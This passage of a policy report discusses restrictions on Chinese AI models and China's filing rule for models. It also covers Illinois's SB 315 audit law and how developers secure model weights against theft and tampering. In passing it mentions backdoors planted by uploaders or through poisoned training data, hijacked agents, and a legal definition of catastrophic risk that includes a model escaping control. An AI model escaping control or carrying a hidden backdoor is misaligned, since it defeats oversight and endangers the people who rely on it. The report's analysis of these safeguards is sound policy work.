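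Neither result shows that the developer's nationality is the cause. CAISI compared one Chinese developer's models with those of two American companies, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. The gap on malicious requests probably reflects how much safety training each company did, and anyone can cheaply remove such training from an American open-weight model. An agency worried about hijacked agents would learn more by running the same test on the exact copy of the model it plans to use.

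### China's filing rule

China's restriction depends on official approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to undergo a security assessment and file details with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, added a requirement that a provider building on another company's foundation model must use one that is on file with the authorities.

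This rule names no country, but it would exclude a foreign open-weight model that nobody had filed, even if it ran on a Chinese server and tests found no fault in it. The rule also gives officials a known company to question about the base model. Approval of the developer's model does not prove that a provider runs the same weights, so a regulator would still need to compare hashes.

TC260-003 is no longer the latest text. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. A company planning a service in China should take the requirement for third-party models from that standard, because the 2024 wording may have changed.

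### Whether origin is a useful test

Origin is an attractive criterion because a buyer can often establish it in minutes, while searching for an unknown backdoor may take millions of prompts and still fail. If a government can compel a developer to cooperate in secret, customers have some reason to avoid that developer even without evidence of a fault. Restricting Chinese models early also saves money if companies would otherwise build them into many products and have to remove them later. The House Homeland Security Committee says replacing a model can take months.

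The reasoning behind country-of-origin restrictions is sound for hosted services, because the developer's location largely determines who can demand the data. It is weaker for downloaded weights, whose country-of-origin label may be missing or misleading. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face in March 2026. Lineage tests can identify some undeclared derivatives, but the buyer has to run them. Even a well-known American developer's name doesn't rule out Chinese origins, since NVIDIA has models partly derived from Qwen.

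An origin test can also create a false sense of security, because an American uploader could plant a backdoor in an American model and the model would still pass.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Outlook India, says a ban on private use could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, since the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says a ban could harm start-ups that depend on them. Both prefer procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models, together with published findings about the security risks. This approach seems better, because the government can set conditions as a buyer that it could not impose on everyone, and published tests would also help private companies.

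Restrictions on Chinese models are difficult in practice because good substitutes are lacking. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones when companies rent access, and that American open-weight models are not as good. In August 2026, 60% of US token requests through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In their letter to DoorDash, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen acknowledged the lower costs and greater customisation of these models, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications".

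Cursor can consider leaving Kimi partly because SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models. A small company like the water firm has no in-house model to switch to, so if a customer's rule excluded its base model, it would have to pay more for a closed American model or repeat its testing on a weaker open one.

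## Illinois's law on independent audits of developers

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor to examine how they manage serious risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate how large developers manage these risks, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

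### Which developers need an audit

A "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an audit. Smaller ones must still publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about the most serious incidents.

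The computation threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The base model in the water example took 6×10^24 operations, about a seventeenth of the Illinois threshold, so its developer would not need an audit regardless of its revenue.

The law counts computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning or other material changes. It is unclear whether a company that modifies someone else's model must include the original developer's computation. Suppose a company adds 2×10^25 operations to a model that took 9×10^25. The company is a frontier developer if both count, because the total is 1.1×10^26, but it is well below the threshold if only its own work counts. The answer could matter for Cursor, whose reported revenue is about four times the Illinois minimum. Cursor has disclosed the base model's share of Composer 2's computation, but not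 the total. Most people who modify models earn far too little for this question to affect them.

Publishing weights counts as deploying a model, because the law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, change or copy. The law might therefore cover a foreign developer whose weights people download in Illinois, but the state would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no presence in the US.

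### What the auditor checks

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control.

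The auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements, kept the framework up to date, published the required reports on new models and avoided materially false statements about its compliance.

One of the framework's ten topics is how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. Because this topic covers only unreleased weights, the protection ends when the developer publishes them, much as it does under the EU's code of practice. The law does not require the developer to publish a hash or sign the file.

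The law lists the topics a framework must cover but leaves most of the content to the developer. If a developer promises that two named employees will approve every change to unreleased weights, the auditor can check the records for changes with only one approval. A promise of "appropriate access controls" is much harder to break. Since a developer can be fined for not following its own framework, it has a reason to promise less. However, it must also explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and a developer that commits to a detailed standard gives the auditor something specific to test.

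The first auditors may have only a short record to examine, because the Illinois framework requirement also begins on 1 January 2028. Large developers should have some earlier records, since California already requires them to publish and follow a framework.

### The auditor's independence

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. The law doesn't name a standard, set up a licence for auditors or specifically require expertise in detecting tampering.

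The developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes to be rehired next year has some reason to avoid a harsh report, and the law does not require developers to change auditors periodically. The report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the methods used, which gives readers some basis for judging the report.

The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including full versions of documents it has published in redacted form. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These restrictions protect valuable secrets but could make it hard for the auditor to defend a disputed finding later.

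### What the public sees, and the penalties

The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The developer can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where possible. It could therefore remove a finding about a weakness in how it protects weights. State officials can ask for access to the report, but that provision also allows redactions. Another section keeps unredacted reports in the state's possession secret, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some, but they did not give officials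 a clear right to them.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Members of the public cannot sue under the law. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. The EU can fine the same company up to €15 million for breaking EU rules on AI models.

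### Audits under other US measures

Illinois took most of its definitions and thresholds from California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is that Illinois requires an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the other two laws as generally relying on developers to assess themselves and disclose the results, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that neither requires an annual independent audit.

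California has since passed a law about the auditors themselves. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must register with the state from January 2029. The auditor gives the report to the audited company. A March 2026 draft, listed in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*, defined a covered audit as one required by another state law. If the final law kept that definition, the registry does not itself require any new audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 together with SB 813, which news reporter Ramos describes as a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

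In September 2026, six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

| Measure | Must an outsider examine security or model integrity? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, including how the developer protects unreleased weights | The public and the state, with redactions |
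| California AB 1405 | Apparently not; it regulates auditors | The audited company |
| New York RAISE Act | No | There is no required audit report; developers publish their own disclosures |
| White House accord | It provides for an outside auditor, but is voluntary | Unclear |

Illinois will let developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the federal rule requires equivalent audits. The accord probably would not qualify because nobody can enforce it.

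### Theft and tampering

An audit of "weight security" may look at how well a developer prevents theft, tampering or both. Theft means copying the weights and leaving the original file unchanged, while tampering changes what users receive and may not involve taking a copy out of the company. Restricting access to the storage system helps against both. Limiting how much data can leave the network makes theft harder but doesn't stop an employee from editing the file in place. A signature makes later changes to the file detectable but doesn't prevent copying.

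Once a developer publishes its weights, only tampering still matters, and it becomes a bigger concern as more people upload copies.

The best-developed criteria mostly concern theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a 2024 report that the company's chief executive wrote with the research organisation RAND. The report identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls for the third level, which is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue to address 31 of the most feasible attacks.

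RAND expects developers to need six to twelve months to put the controls in place, so a developer that started when RAND published them in August 2026 could finish before the first Illinois audit. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) covers the fifth level, which should withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

These lists would give an auditor specific things to check, but a perfect score would mainly show that the weights were hard to steal. The controls against insiders are more useful to someone who downloads the model, because they may also stop an employee from altering the weights before release.

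ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including responsibilities and risk assessments. Companies can be certified against it, but the certificate covers the company's management system, not a model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to review ISO 42001 certificates and similar reports and to confirm that they cover the places where the company trains and runs its models. For example, a certificate for an office chatbot project would be poor evidence about the weights in a training cluster.

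### Criteria that would help a downloader

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also lists checks that come much closer to what the water firm needs.

| Control | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|
| Integrity checks | Hashes for every released version, checked at least once a year and whenever the model changes hands |
| Signing | A signature on every version before release, protected signing keys and a safe way for users to get the public key |
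| Scanning | Scans of model files throughout their life, with problems reported to companies that use them |
| Open-model risks | Tests for weaknesses specific to open weights, and advice on using them safely |
| Secure formats | File formats and conversion processes that reduce the risk of running malicious code |

These guidelines still need work. They suggest "weight obfuscation" for open models, which is odd because developers publish open weights so that people can use and change them. The detailed steps for secure formats appear in the guide for model providers but seem to be written for companies that connect models to other software.

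The alliance tells auditors who examine a company's development process to start with a complete list of its models, compare the list with the training logs to find any missing models, and inspect a sample. Sampling keeps the work manageable, but even a well-run audit can miss a bad file. If a developer has released 40 versions and forgotten to sign two, an auditor who picks ten at random has a 56% chance of missing both.

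### What an audit says about a downloaded file

If the water firm's base model had been large enough for the Illinois law to apply, and its developer had a clean audit, the firm would have some reason to think that nobody had altered the weights without permission before release. A hash cannot establish this. The audit could therefore strengthen the case for using the developer's original.

The audit would not show that the original was free of backdoors from poisoned training data, because the law does not require the auditor to test the weights. The audit is also annual, so the developer may have released the model after the auditor finished.

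The audit would have almost no value for the firm's actual copy. The uploader fine-tuned and compressed the model after its release, and the auditor examined neither the uploader nor the new file. The firm could hire an auditor to check its own handling of the copy against the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines. This might give the utilities confidence that the file had not changed since the firm downloaded it, but it would not reveal what the uploader had done.

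The firm could not rely on Illinois to warn it about tampering either. A developer must report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to them, only if this causes death or bodily injury or the event meets another of the law's definitions of a critical incident. A developer that found a changed file on its servers before anyone was hurt might not have to report it. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2029, legislators will receive an annual summary, but it will not name companies and so would not help a user identify an affected file.

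### Whether audits change what developers do

Illinois has no results yet because the first audits are more than a year away. An earlier RAND report examined how high-risk industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, get companies to follow security standards. It used case studies and expert interviews to identify four elements that matter for compliance. The report is useful for designing an audit system, but it does not measure how many thefts or other incidents audits prevent.

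In Schorlemmer and colleagues' comparison of software registries, the registry that required signing had far more signatures than the others, but many of its signatures were invalid. This is indirect evidence that a requirement may be better at getting companies to do something than at getting them to do it properly. An auditor could catch some of those failures by testing the work, but would miss them by only checking for the right documents.

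The comparison with older industries is limited because the Illinois law grants weaker powers. The US nuclear regulator sets detailed rules and can order a plant to shut down. Under the Illinois law, developers largely write their own frameworks, and the penalty for breaking them is a fine. AI developers also change their models and computer systems quickly, so an annual audit may go out of date sooner than one of a power plant.

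Checking whether a developer has fixed the problems each auditor found a year earlier would be a better way to judge the audits than counting reported thefts. Better security reduces thefts, but better monitoring finds more of them. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check for such fixes. The Illinois law requires the report to include any recommendations for improving compliance, but does not expressly require the next auditor to check whether the developer followed them.
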